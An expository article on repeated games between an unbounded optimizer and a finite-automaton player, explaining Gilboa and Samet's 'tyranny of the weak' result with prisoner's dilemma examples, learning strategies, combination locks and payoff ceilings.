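# The tyranny of the weak: how a limited player can gain from an unlimited opponent in repeated games

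## Repeated games between an unbounded player and a finite automaton

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice over and over, and each can base its next action on what the others have done so far. Economists use such games to study cooperation, price competition and bargaining between parties who cannot rely on a contract. Much of the theory assumes that a player can carry out any plan, however complicated. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak*, dropped that assumption for one player only. That player, the automaton player, must act through a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, while its opponent, the optimizer, has no computational limit. They proved that the optimizer has a strategy that does best against every machine of a broad class, and that in some games the automaton player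 can exploit this.

### The game and its repetition

In a stage game, each of two players picks an action from a finite list without seeing the other's pick, and their two actions determine each player's payoff. The main example here is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

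A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the opponent. A dominant strategy is a best response to every strategy of the opponent. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection is dominant because it earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both players to defect, although both would earn more if they both cooperated.

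In the repeated game, the players play the stage game infinitely many times, and after each round both see what the other did. The history is the record of all past actions, and a strategy assigns an action to every possible history, including histories that never occur. Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that even for a prisoner's dilemma of a hundred rounds, writing out the number of strategies would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

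Payoffs in an endless game have no finite total, so theorists compare averages. If a player receives $u_t$ in round $t$, its long-run average payoff is

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t .$$

The long-run average payoff is the value at which a player's average per round settles or, if the average never settles, the lowest value to which it keeps returning. Suppose a player gets 1 for one round, 3 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 3 for the next eight, and so on. Its average swings for ever between about 5/3 and 7/3, so its long-run average payoff is 5/3. No finite stretch of play affects this measure, so a player can do badly for a million rounds without lowering its long-run average, provided that it does well from then on. This is a strong assumption, and it favours a player who wants time to study an opponent.

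Defecting is dominant in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but always defecting is not dominant in the repeated game. For example, suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. Always defecting against it earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a long-run average of 1, while always cooperating earns 3. Two players who both use tit-for-tat are in Nash equilibrium, because neither can average more than 3 against the other. Two players who both always defect are also in equilibrium.

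### Strategies as machines

A finite automaton carries out a strategy with a fixed amount of memory. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and an action for each state. A transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the opponent's last action. The table shows three machines that Rubinstein (1986) describes in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*; each starts in its friendly state.

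| Machine | State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Friendly | Cooperate | Friendly | Retaliating |
| | Retaliating | Defect | Friendly | Retaliating |
| Grim | Friendly | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| | Hostile | Defect | Hostile | Hostile |
| Three-round punisher | Friendly | Cooperate | Friendly | Punishing 1 |
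| | Punishing 1 | Defect | Punishing 2 | Punishing 2 |
| | Punishing 2 | Defect | Punishing 3 | Punishing 3 |
| | Punishing 3 | Defect | Friendly | Friendly |

Suppose the optimizer plays cooperate, defect, defect, cooperate, cooperate against tit-for-tat. The machine cooperates in the first two rounds, defects in the third and fourth, and cooperates again in the fifth. The optimizer's payoffs are 3, 4, 1, 0 and 3. It gained one point by defecting in the second round and lost three in the fourth to restore cooperation.

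An automaton is connected if, from any of its states, some sequence of the opponent's actions leads to any other. Tit-for-tat and the three-round punisher are connected. Grim is not, since nothing the opponent does will bring it out of the hostile state. Fortnow and Whang call such strategies "vengeful", and Gilboa and Samet excluded them when they looked for a dominant strategy. A player who does not know which machine it faces has to experiment, and one machine may punish forever the same first-round action that another rewards forever, so no opening is best against both. Against a connected automaton, the player can recover from any mistake because it can always bring the machine back to an earlier state.

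Many strategies are beyond any finite automaton. One is to defect in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on and cooperate in all the others, whatever the opponent does. Against an opponent who does the same thing every round, a machine with n states returns to an earlier state within n rounds and repeats itself from then on, whereas the gaps between defections in this strategy keep growing. The number of states limits how much the machine can store, but its designer chooses what to store. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, contrasts this with a player who recalls only the last few rounds. An automaton can retain one event from the distant past and discard everything since. Rubinstein concedes that the machine is a somewhat artificial model of a decision maker, but defends it as a reasonable tool in the absence of a better-established one.

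### How far one player can hold the other down

The holding level is the lowest payoff to which one player can hold an opponent who foresees each of its actions and answers it optimally. If $u(a,b)$ is the opponent's payoff when the opponent plays $a$ and the player holding it down plays $b$, the holding level is

$$\min_b\ \max_a\ u(a,b).$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who foresees cooperation will defect and get 4. An opponent who foresees defection can do no better than defect too, and gets 1. The holding level is the lower of these payoffs, 1.

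Matching pennies gives a very different result. Each player shows heads or tails, and the optimizer wins 1 from the automaton player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The optimizer can foresee the automaton player's move and match it, so it wins every round. Its holding level is therefore 1, the highest payoff in the game. The automaton player has nothing to bargain with because it cannot reward or punish the optimizer. Fortnow and Whang contrast this with the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can do both by choosing between actions that leave its opponent a best payoff of 4 or of 1.

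All of this depends on the automaton player being deterministic. If it could toss a real coin each round, foresight would be useless, and the optimizer's holding level in matching pennies would fall to 0. (In the prisoner's dilemma coin tossing would change nothing, because defection is the optimizer's best answer to any mixture, and the mixture that hurts it most is certain defection.)

The optimizer does not need unlimited power to win at matching pennies, but it does need exponentially more states than its opponent. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) proves that for every n a single machine can beat every n-state machine in all but finitely many rounds. That machine has $2^n$ states, up to a factor polynomial in n, and no machine much smaller than that will do. Ben-Porath shows that when both players draw their machines at random before play begins, the larger machine's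 advantage disappears as both grow, provided its size grows more slowly than exponentially in the smaller one's. In matching pennies each side then averages close to 0.

### Why the theory of unlimited players leaves the division open

For two players with no computational limits, the standard result is the folk theorem. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing the outcomes of the stage game over time. If both players care only about their long-run averages, then every feasible pair that gives each of them more than its holding level is the result of some Nash equilibrium.

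Some equilibria are very unequal. Suppose that players A and B both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds A defects and B cooperates. A averages 3.5 and B averages 1.5. Each will defect forever if the other departs from this routine. Departing would bring B an average of at most 1, so going along is a best response. With the roles reversed, B averages 3.5. A longer routine can give one player an average just under 3⅔ while leaving the other barely more than 1. Every division in between is also an equilibrium, including an even split of 3 each, so the theory alone does not settle who gets the larger share.

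Rubinstein points out that even when both players are finite automata, they can sustain practically the whole range of divisions, because a routine and a threat to defect forever take only a finite number of states. A sharper prediction requires adding something to the model.

### From two limited players to one

According to Ben-Porath, Robert Aumann proposed using finite automata to distinguish simple strategies from complicated ones, and Abraham Neyman (1985) and Rubinstein (1986) then independently produced the first studies. Each limited both players, but for different purposes.

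Neyman limited the number of states an automaton could have and studied a prisoner's dilemma of known, finite length. Unlimited players defect throughout this game, because both defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. An automaton with fewer states than there are rounds cannot count to the last round against an opponent who always cooperates. Neyman showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium when the number of states is limited, even if the limit is very high.

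Rubinstein kept the game infinite and did not limit the number of states a machine could have. His players care about average payoff first, and between two machines that earn the same they prefer the one with fewer states. This preference is enough to rule out permanent cooperation. A player whose opponent always cooperates never uses the state kept for punishment and so drops it, and the opponent, no longer facing punishment, will defect.

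Gilboa and Samet studied repeated games between a player limited to finite automata and an unbounded opponent. Tel Aviv University issued their working paper, *Bounded versus unbounded rationality: the strength of weakness*, in 1987 (Gilboa and Samet, 1987). When the paper was published two years later, the subtitle had become "the tyranny of the weak", which is closer to the unbounded player's view of the result.

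### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

"Weak" here describes limits on the strategies a player can carry out, not on the player's ability to choose among them. Ben-Porath separates the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of selecting one, and suggests reading his model as one in which players of unlimited ability have to use limited devices. Rubinstein makes the same distinction. His model penalizes players for the complexity of operating a rule but leaves aside the difficulty of working out which rule is best.

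The automaton player is limited in carrying out a strategy but not in choosing one, so it can work out in advance how the optimizer will answer each machine and pick its machine accordingly. Suppose a shop owner spends a month deciding how to respond to a competitor's prices, then leaves the clerk a card with two lines of instructions. The clerk can do only what the card says, but the owner may have written it with the competitor's likely reaction in mind. The automaton player corresponds to the owner and the card together. Gilboa and Samet's result does not show that a player would gain if it could follow any plan but did not know which plan was good.

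The optimizer has neither limit, though it hardly needs this freedom against an automaton it already knows. If that automaton has n states, some best response has at most n states, since it can track the automaton's current state and play the right action for each. The optimizer needs its extra power when it does not yet know which automaton it is playing.

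## How the unbounded player learns and answers any automaton

Finding a best response to a known automaton is much like planning a route through its states. Each action the optimizer takes moves the automaton from one state to the next and earns a known payoff, because the state determines the automaton's action and the two actions determine the payoff. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) credits Gilboa and Samet with showing that some best response is always a simple cycle, a loop that returns to its starting state without visiting any other state twice. The optimizer steers the automaton to the loop and then repeats it forever.

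A long route through an automaton with n states can be broken into loops by removing each loop as soon as the route returns to a state. Fewer than n rounds are left over, so the route's average payoff is almost exactly a weighted average of the loops' average payoffs. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so no route does better in the long run than the best single loop.

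For example, tit-for-two-tats defects only if the other player defected in both of the last two rounds. It has three states, and in the prisoner's dilemma the optimizer can choose among four loops:

| Optimizer's loop | Payoffs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate every round | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 3 | 3.5 |
| Defect, defect, cooperate | 4, 4, 0 | 2⅔ |
| Defect every round, once the machine has begun to retaliate | 1 | 1 |

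The best response is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. Large automata have too many loops to compare one by one, but Freund and colleagues note that dynamic programming finds the best loop efficiently by building the best long routes out of the best short ones.

### Finding out which automaton it is

An optimizer that does not know its opponent can start by listing all automata, smallest first. There are only finitely many of each size, so every possible opponent has a place on the list. With two actions per player, there are at most 2 automata with one state, 64 with two and 5,832 with three, including many that behave alike.

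In matching pennies, the optimizer needs little more than the list of possible opponents. Fortnow and Whang have it assume that it faces the first opponent on the list and play whatever wins against that opponent. When it loses a round, it crosses that opponent out and assumes the next one. It loses at most one round for each entry ahead of the true opponent and wins all the others. Fortnow and Whang use the same argument against all polynomial-time programs, not only automata. These are programs whose computing time per round grows no faster than some fixed power of the round number.

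Gilboa and Samet proved a similar result for all zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The optimizer can push the automaton player's long-run average payoff down to its security level, the most the player can guarantee itself, whichever finite automaton that player uses. Correct predictions are enough, because an optimizer who foresees each action can always choose the reply that hurts the automaton player most.

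In the prisoner's dilemma, correct predictions can leave the optimizer far short of its best payoff. Suppose the opponent plays suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. The optimizer first guesses the simplest machine, one that always cooperates, and defects against it. The opponent defects too, so the optimizer moves to its next guess, a machine that always defects. The best reply to that machine is to keep defecting, which the opponent copies. From then on, every prediction is correct, but the optimizer earns 1 per round when it could have earned 3 by cooperating.

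The optimizer therefore has to test its guess against rival guesses. Since it remembers the whole history, it can work out which state each automaton on the list would now be in. Any two automata that fit the history will either behave alike from now on whatever the optimizer does, in which case it does not matter which one it faces, or respond differently to some sequence of its actions. Playing that sequence rules out at least one of them. In the example, a single cooperation is enough. The optimizer loses 1 point by cooperating, and the opponent's cooperation in the next round rules out the machine that always defects.

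Put together, the strategy runs as follows:

1. Take the first connected automaton on the list that fits everything seen so far.
2. Steer it to its best loop and repeat that loop.
3. In round k⁴, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, interrupt the loop and test the guess against every other automaton among the first k on the list that still fits the history.
4. Whenever a prediction fails, discard the guess and return to the first step.

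If the true automaton is in place 500 on the list, by the end of the 500th test the optimizer's guess is either that automaton or one that will behave exactly like it from then on. All the earlier mistakes fall within a finite number of rounds, so they don't affect the long-run average. The tests never stop, because the optimizer cannot rule out that the true automaton is further down the list, but they take up a shrinking share of the rounds. If two automata with at most k states each differ at all, they differ within 2k rounds, so the kth test and the return to the loop take at most 2k² rounds. Tests account for at most about 2 per cent of the first million rounds, and for less than a tenth of one per cent of the first trillion. Connectedness ensures that the optimizer can always bring the automaton back to its best loop after a test.

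This is the first half of Gilboa and Samet's result, that the optimizer has a dominant strategy against connected automata. Fortnow and Whang restate the theorem for every stage game and add that a computer program can carry out the strategy and that no other strategy, computable or not, does better. A finite automaton could not replace the program. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, point out that an automaton can carry out a best response to another automaton, but finding one may be more than any automaton can do. A Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, can always find one.

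### Automata that never forgive

Two small machines are enough to show that the theorem fails without connectedness. The first, grim, cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. The second, which might be called contrary, cooperates in the first round, then forever plays the opposite of the other player's first move. The table gives the best average payoff the optimizer can still get after each opening move.

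| Optimizer's first move | Against grim | Against contrary |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 1 | 4 |

Whichever move the optimizer makes, there is a machine against which it has thrown away 2 or 3 points per round for good.

Fortnow and Whang still allowed unforgiving machines but weakened the standard a strategy must meet. They call a strategy "eventually dominant" if, against each opponent, there is some finite number of rounds after which it does at least as well as every other strategy that made the same moves up to that point. This definition allows the optimizer to make mistakes in the early rounds that it can never repair. Fortnow and Whang prove that an eventually dominant strategy exists against all finite automata, connected or not, and that a program can carry it out.

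The proof adds one step to the argument for connected machines. Every finite automaton has at least one group of states that it cannot leave once it enters, and in which every state can be reached from every other. The optimizer first plays a sequence of actions long and varied enough to drive the automaton into such a group, after which the automaton is in effect connected.

For grim, the only such group is the hostile state. The optimizer drives the machine there by defecting and then earns 1 per round, while a player who had always cooperated would be earning 3. The strategy still counts as eventually dominant, because every strategy with the same opening has also triggered grim. The extended theorem is therefore much weaker than the original, since it guarantees only that the optimizer does as well as possible from the state in which its experiments have left the machine.

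### How many rounds learning takes

A dominant strategy has to end up at the right loop, but it may take a very long time to get there. Fortnow and Whang proved that no strategy can avoid this delay in the prisoner's dilemma. Their proof uses a family of machines that Freund and colleagues call combination locks. Each machine has a secret sequence of cooperations and defections. It defects until the optimizer has played the sequence, and then cooperates for as long as the optimizer defects. If the optimizer cooperates even once, the machine locks again. These machines are connected, so Gilboa and Samet's theorem applies to them, and the best response is to play the sequence and then defect forever, for an average payoff of 4.

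Until the lock opens, the optimizer earns at most 1 per round and sees only defections. It can't tell from them how close it has come, so it can only try sequences. A lock with n states opens after a particular sequence of n − 1 moves, so there are $2^{n-1}$ possible sequences. The first attempt takes n − 1 rounds, and each later round completes at most one new attempt. For any strategy and any n above 2, some sequence therefore remains untried after $2^{n-1}$ rounds. With 31 states, that is more than a billion rounds, or 34 years at one round per second. If the lock opened then, the optimizer would need almost a thousand more years to raise its average to 3.9.

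The same bound holds for every game with two actions per player in which the opponent's choice affects the best payoff the optimizer can get. In matching pennies, that payoff is the same whatever the opponent chooses, and Fortnow and Whang give a strategy that needs only a polynomial number of rounds. This strategy also works against every finite automaton, connected or not, without a grace period, because no state is worse for the optimizer than any other.

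The unbounded player has to work out which state the machine is in. The player first assumes that the machine has at most n states, then plays a fixed probing sequence, notes the machine's responses, and treats equal responses as a sign that the machine has ended up in the same state. For each response, the player builds up, one move at a time, a continuation that wins every round. Each new move is easy to find, because if heads loses, tails would have won. If a continuation that used to win loses, two different states must have produced the same response. The player then adds the continuation to the probing sequence, which can now tell those two states apart. This can happen at most n(n − 1)/2 times, because there are at most that many pairs of states to separate. Once a continuation has won n² + 3n rounds in a row, the machine must be going round a loop, and the player repeats the moves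 that win against it. If the results contradict the assumed number of states, the player doubles the number and starts again.

Combination locks are hard to learn because they contain a state that hardly any sequence of actions reaches. Freund and colleagues showed that when random play soon visits all of a machine's states, a program can learn to play nearly optimally against it in a polynomial number of rounds. This holds for any game, even if the machine chooses its action in each state by tossing a biased coin.

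Freund and colleagues also studied opponents that a player has to induce to cooperate, using a game called contract in which a player earns 1 only when both sides sign. A player makes a sacrifice by declining to sign when the opponent is willing. One type of opponent has a private list of delays and signs only if the number of rounds since one of the player's sacrifices is on that list. A player who always signs soon has no sacrifices recent enough to count and never earns anything again. Freund and colleagues' program learns the two shortest delays on the list and then alternates between blocks of sacrifices and blocks of signing, which earns at least half of the best possible payoff.

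### Opponents with no best reply

So far an automaton's current state and the optimizer's last action have always determined its next state. If an automaton can instead move between states at random, the optimizer may have no best response at all, even in matching pennies. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that starts by showing heads. Each time the optimizer plays tails, it loses the round, and the machine has an even chance of moving, without any visible sign, into a state where heads wins every round from then on. If the optimizer switches to heads before the machine has moved, it averages 0 forever. Waiting k rounds before switching gives an expected average of $1-2^{-k}$, so waiting one more round always helps, but a player who waits forever averages −1. Random moves also make the best payoff harder to compute. Freund and colleagues proved that even approximating it against a known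 machine of this kind is PSPACE-complete, which means as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

Deterministic opponents can reward waiting in the same way if they can count without limit. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) gives a simple example. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, its opponent defects until the other player first defects. If that happens in round t, the opponent then defects in one round out of every t + 1 and cooperates in the rest. A player who first defects in round t and always defects afterwards averages (4t + 1)/(t + 1), which is 2.5 for t = 1, 3.7 for t = 9 and 3.97 for t = 99. The average rises with t but never reaches 4, and a player who never defects averages 0.

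A grace period would be enough against this opponent, because the player's best continuation is clear once it has defected. Fortnow and Whang constructed a polynomial-time opponent for which no grace period is long enough. It keeps a running total of the rewards the player earns by waiting, and gives them out only while the player is not waiting. A first spell of n rounds of waiting adds n/(n + 1) of one half to the total, a second spell of n rounds adds n/(n + 1) of one quarter, and so on. After any finite history, the player could still raise its eventual average by waiting longer in some later spell, so every strategy has a better one that begins the same way.

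Another of the paper's polynomial-time opponents does have a best response, but no computer program can carry it out. The opponent goes through all possible programs, repeatedly checking whether the player's moves at certain test rounds are the ones a given program would have made. When it finds a match, it defects for about as many rounds as have been played so far. Every program eventually matches itself, again and again, so no program can average more than 2.5. A player who always did the opposite of what the program under test would do could average 4, but it would have to know in advance whether each program ever arrives at an answer. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general.

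Dargaj and Simonsen proved that a player can face a computable strategy with no best response, or with only uncomputable ones, if and only if the player's holding level is lower than its highest payoff in the game. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, with a holding level of 1 and a highest payoff of 4. For the optimizer in matching pennies both numbers are 1, so it has a best response to every deterministic strategy. Gilboa and Samet's theorem for the prisoner's dilemma therefore does not extend from finite machines to opponents that run ordinary computer programs.

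### Discounting and short games

The dominance result also depends on how much the optimizer values future payoffs. Economists often assume that players discount, so that a payoff one round later counts for only a fraction δ of the same payoff now. Fortnow and Whang's results carry over to discounted games only in the limit as δ approaches one, that is, as players become more patient. With a fixed δ, the optimizer may lose more by exploring than it later gains.

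Suppose that δ is 0.99 and the optimizer knows it faces a combination lock with a 20-move sequence, with all 1,048,576 sequences equally likely. If it always defects, it earns 1 point per round. Opening the lock would add 3 points in every later round, or about 300 points in total after discounting. Each cooperation during the search loses 1 point and can be part of at most 20 of the sequences tried. The chance that one of these is the right sequence is about 20 in a million, so the expected gain from cooperating is less than 0.006 points. The optimizer therefore does best to defect from the first round on, and it never learns which lock it faces unless the secret sequence is 20 defections. Had it known the sequence, it could have earned the equivalent of more than 3 points per round. The same reasoning rules out a search in an undiscounted game of 1,000 rounds, where opening the lock could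 add at most 3,000 points.

Uncomputable replies are also a problem under discounting. Nachbar and Zame proved that in a large class of discounted repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some programs have no best response that any program could carry out.

More computing power can only partly make up for impatience. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, propose a model in which payoffs shrink with the time a player spends computing, so a player with a faster computer is in effect more patient. A faster computer shortens calculation but does not reduce the number of rounds needed to open a combination lock, because the optimizer sees only one of the machine's moves per round. Extra rounds can, however, make up for a slow computer. Fortnow and Whang point out that their strategy against automata can run in polynomial time per round if it plays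 simply for an exponential number of rounds and uses the time it is allowed over that long history for its calculations.

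## How the automaton player turns that answer to its own gain

The optimizer's strategy does best against every connected automaton, but the automaton player alone chooses which automaton the optimizer meets. The automaton player can work out beforehand how the optimizer will end up playing against each one, so it can pick the one for which the optimizer's best reply gives the automaton player the highest payoff. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail".

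Here is how four simple machines for the prisoner's dilemma compare:

| Machine | Optimizer's best reply | Optimizer's average | Automaton player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 4 | 0 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Alternate between defecting and cooperating | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat is the best choice of the four. To earn more than 3, the automaton player needs a machine that sometimes defects against a cooperating optimizer and still makes cooperation the optimizer's best reply.

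### A machine that earns 3.5

The following four-state machine is an invented illustration, not an example taken from Gilboa and Samet's paper. It starts in state A.

| State | Action | Next state if the optimizer cooperates | Next state if the optimizer defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperate | B | P1 |
| B | Defect | A | P1 |
| P1 | Defect | P2 | P1 |
| P2 | Defect | A | P1 |

While the optimizer cooperates, the machine alternates between states A and B, cooperating in one round and defecting in the next. Any defection by the optimizer sends the machine to P1, the first of two punishment states in which it defects. The optimizer then has to cooperate twice in a row, through P1 and P2, to bring it back to A. The machine is connected, because defecting leads from every state to P1, and cooperating leads from P1 through P2 and A to B.

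Some best reply is always a simple loop, and this machine has only five:

| Loop | Optimizer's actions | Optimizer's payoffs | Optimizer's average | Automaton player's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| A, P1, P2 | Defect, cooperate, cooperate | 4, 0, 0 | 1⅓ | 2⅔ |
| P1 | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, P1, P2 | Cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
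| P1, P2 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The optimizer's best reply is to cooperate in every round. It then earns 1.5 per round, and the automaton player earns 3.5. Each would have earned 3 from mutual cooperation, so the automaton player gains 0.5 per round and the optimizer loses 1.5.

The optimizer could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting in state A, but two rounds at 0 would follow. One round of punishment would be too little. If P1 led straight back to A, the optimizer could alternate between defecting and cooperating for an average of 2, and the automaton player would also get only 2. (B and P2 react in the same way, so a machine with one state for both would play identically with three states. Keeping them apart makes the routine and the punishment easier to follow.)

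The optimizer always cooperates in reply to this particular machine. If the automaton player tried to take more by switching to a machine that always defects, the optimizer would find out, because it never stops testing its guess. It would then defect too, and both would earn 1. So the automaton player has to leave the optimizer enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

A strategy is dominant if it does best against each machine taken separately, so a dominant strategy can earn only 1.5 even though two tit-for-tat players would earn 3 each. The optimizer's strategy earns 4 against a machine that always cooperates, 3 against tit-for-tat and 1.5 against the four-state machine, and no other strategy earns more against any of them. The automaton player chooses the four-state machine because the optimizer will accept 1.5 when it can get nothing better.

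### How much the automaton player can take

Two facts limit the automaton player's gain. Once the optimizer has identified a machine, it can foresee each of the machine's actions, so its best reply earns it at least its holding level. And each player's long-run average is a weighted average of its payoffs in the stage game, where the weights are the shares of rounds in which each outcome occurs. The automaton player's ceiling is therefore the highest average that any set of shares can give it while leaving the optimizer at least its holding level. Let $u(a,b)$ and $v(a,b)$ be the payoffs of the optimizer and the automaton player when the optimizer plays $a$ and the automaton player plays $b$, and let $w(a,b)$ be the share of rounds with that outcome. The ceiling is

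$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{a,b} w(a,b)\,v(a,b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a,b} w(a,b)\,u(a,b)\ \ge\ \min_b\max_a u(a,b),$$

where the shares are non-negative and add up to 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the easiest way to find the ceiling on the automaton player's average payoff is to add a third of the optimizer's payoff to the automaton player's. This sum is 3 + 1 = 4 when both cooperate and 4 + 0 = 4 when only the automaton player defects. It is 1⅓ in each of the other two outcomes, so its average can't exceed 4. The optimizer's average payoff is at least 1, so the automaton player's is at most 4 − ⅓ = 11/3. To get exactly 11/3, the machine would have to cooperate in a third of the rounds and defect in the rest while the optimizer cooperated in all of them.

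Machines can come as close to 11/3 as their designer likes. For any whole number m, one such machine repeats a cycle of 2m − 1 rounds of defection and m rounds of cooperation for as long as the optimizer cooperates. If the optimizer defects, the machine moves to an extra state, where it defects until the optimizer cooperates, and then restarts the cycle. The optimizer therefore faces at least 2m defections before the machine cooperates again. With m = 1, this is the four-state machine with B and P2 merged.

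| m | States | Optimizer's average if it always cooperates | Optimizer's best alternative | Automaton player's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.333 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.167 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.125 | 1.111 | 3.625 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.034 | 1.033 | 3.655 |

The opponent's best alternative to cooperating throughout is always to cooperate until the last round of the routine, defect there, and then cooperate through the punishment. The advantage of cooperating throughout shrinks quickly as m grows. With m = 10 it is little more than a thousandth of a point per round, so the automaton player gets the last few hundredths of its gain only if the opponent cares about differences that small.

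A machine that earns its owner the ceiling of 11/3 leaves the optimizer exactly 1, which the optimizer can also get by always defecting. If the optimizer always defects, the automaton player also gets 1. Theorists often assume that an indifferent player chooses whatever suits the other player best, and under that assumption the automaton player can get 11/3. Without it, the automaton player has no best machine, because every machine that makes cooperation strictly better for the optimizer earns less than 11/3, and for each one there is another that earns slightly more.

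The same construction works in any game with an outcome that gives the optimizer more than its holding level. The automaton player chooses a routine that gives the optimizer slightly more than that level. If the optimizer departs from the routine, the machine switches for a spell to whichever action holds the optimizer down most. A departure gains the optimizer at most a fixed amount, and each round of punishment earns it less than the routine's average, so a long enough spell makes departing unprofitable. The machine can then return to the routine, which keeps it connected. The routine never needs more than two different outcomes, because the formula has only two constraints on the shares besides their being non-negative.

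### Games with nothing to bargain over

In matching pennies, the optimizer's holding level is 1, which is also its highest payoff. Only shares in which the coins match in every round give it this much, and the automaton player then gets −1. Every machine gives the same result, so the automaton player gains nothing by choosing carefully. The same is true of rock-paper-scissors, which Dargaj and Simonsen also class among the games in which no player can earn more than its holding level.

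For zero-sum games in general, the ceiling coincides with the automaton player's security level, the most it can guarantee itself. Each point for the optimizer is a point lost for the automaton player, so $v(a,b)=-u(a,b)$. If the optimizer gets at least its holding level, the automaton player gets at most

$$-\min_b\max_a u(a,b)\ =\ \max_b\min_a v(a,b),$$

and the right-hand side is the security level. The automaton player can always reach it by playing the same safe action in every round, and it can get no more against an optimizer.

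In Gilboa and Samet's theorem for zero-sum games, the optimizer can drive any finite automaton to this level. The automaton need not be connected, because against an unforgiving machine the optimizer can lose only what it might have earned above its holding level.

How much the automaton player loses through its limits depends on the value of being unpredictable. In matching pennies, a player who tossed a coin each round could average 0, but one restricted to a deterministic machine does a full point worse. In other games the limits do no harm. For example, if the optimizer chooses between left and right, the automaton player's first action might give it 2 against left and 3 against right, and its second action 0 against left and 5 against right. Its security level is 2, from the first action. A player without limits could do no better against a good opponent, who would always choose left,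 so the optimizer gains nothing from predicting the automaton player's moves.

Weakness can't help a player in a game of pure competition, and *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) proves a similar result for players whose computation lowers their payoffs. If the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, then raising one player's payoff for every outcome, for example by reducing the penalty for its computation, can never lower what that player earns in equilibrium. The player's old equilibrium strategy already guaranteed its old payoff whatever the opponent did, and the change can only raise that guarantee. Seeman also gives an example in which an improvement does hurt. In that example, computation lowers both players' payoffs, and the game is no longer purely competitive because one player's loss from computing isn't the other's gain.

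At the other extreme are games in which both players want the same outcome. The automaton player does best with a machine that leads to that outcome, and the players have no conflict over how to divide the payoffs. The automaton player can gain at the optimizer's expense in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where the players' interests conflict but each can still help or harm the other.

### What the limit adds

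Two players without computational limits can end up with 3.5 and 1.5 too, but the folk theorem also allows the reverse division, an even split and everything in between. Gilboa and Samet show that if the optimizer uses its dominant strategy, the automaton player's best choice of machine leads to a division close to the best it could get, which is 11/3 for itself and 1 for the optimizer. The limit thus narrows the divisions that were already possible to those that favour the limited player.

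The selection depends on the optimizer using that strategy. If it plays tit-for-tat instead, the automaton player can get no more than 3, which it gets by choosing tit-for-tat too. Neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though one side is limited. But tit-for-tat is a poor strategy for an unlimited player. Against a machine that always cooperates, it earns 3 instead of 4. Against the four-state machine, it reaches permanent mutual defection by the fifth round and earns 1 instead of 1.5. An optimizer who takes the machine as given should therefore abandon tit-for-tat, though one who could influence the choice of machine might want to keep it.

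Seeman reads Gilboa and Samet's result as a comparison between being limited and being unlimited, and illustrates the gain from being limited with a single-round game. Two players each receive a large number to factor. Factoring earns 1. A player who doesn't factor gets 3 if the other does, and if neither does, both lose 10. One player has a quantum computer that can factor the number, and the other has an ordinary computer that can't. In the only equilibrium, the stronger player factors and gets 1, while the weaker player gets 3. If the weaker player also has a quantum computer, this is still an equilibrium, but there are two more, each of which gives that player only 1. Being weaker had ruled out these worse equilibria, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

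In other cases, a weaker player has a better equilibrium than any available to a stronger version of itself. In another of Seeman's examples, a player has an action that is best whatever the opponent does, and the only equilibrium gives it 3. Adding 2 points to the player's payoff from its other action makes that action dominant instead. The opponent adjusts, and the only equilibrium now gives the player 0.

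A player whose strategy is fixed first often does well in single-round games too. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, study games in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, plays a best response. They prove that the leader's possible payoffs, taken as a whole, are at least as high as its payoffs in the game's Nash equilibria. Their theorem covers leaders who can randomize their actions. It doesn't guarantee the same for the automaton player, who can't randomize and does worse in matching pennies than in equilibrium.

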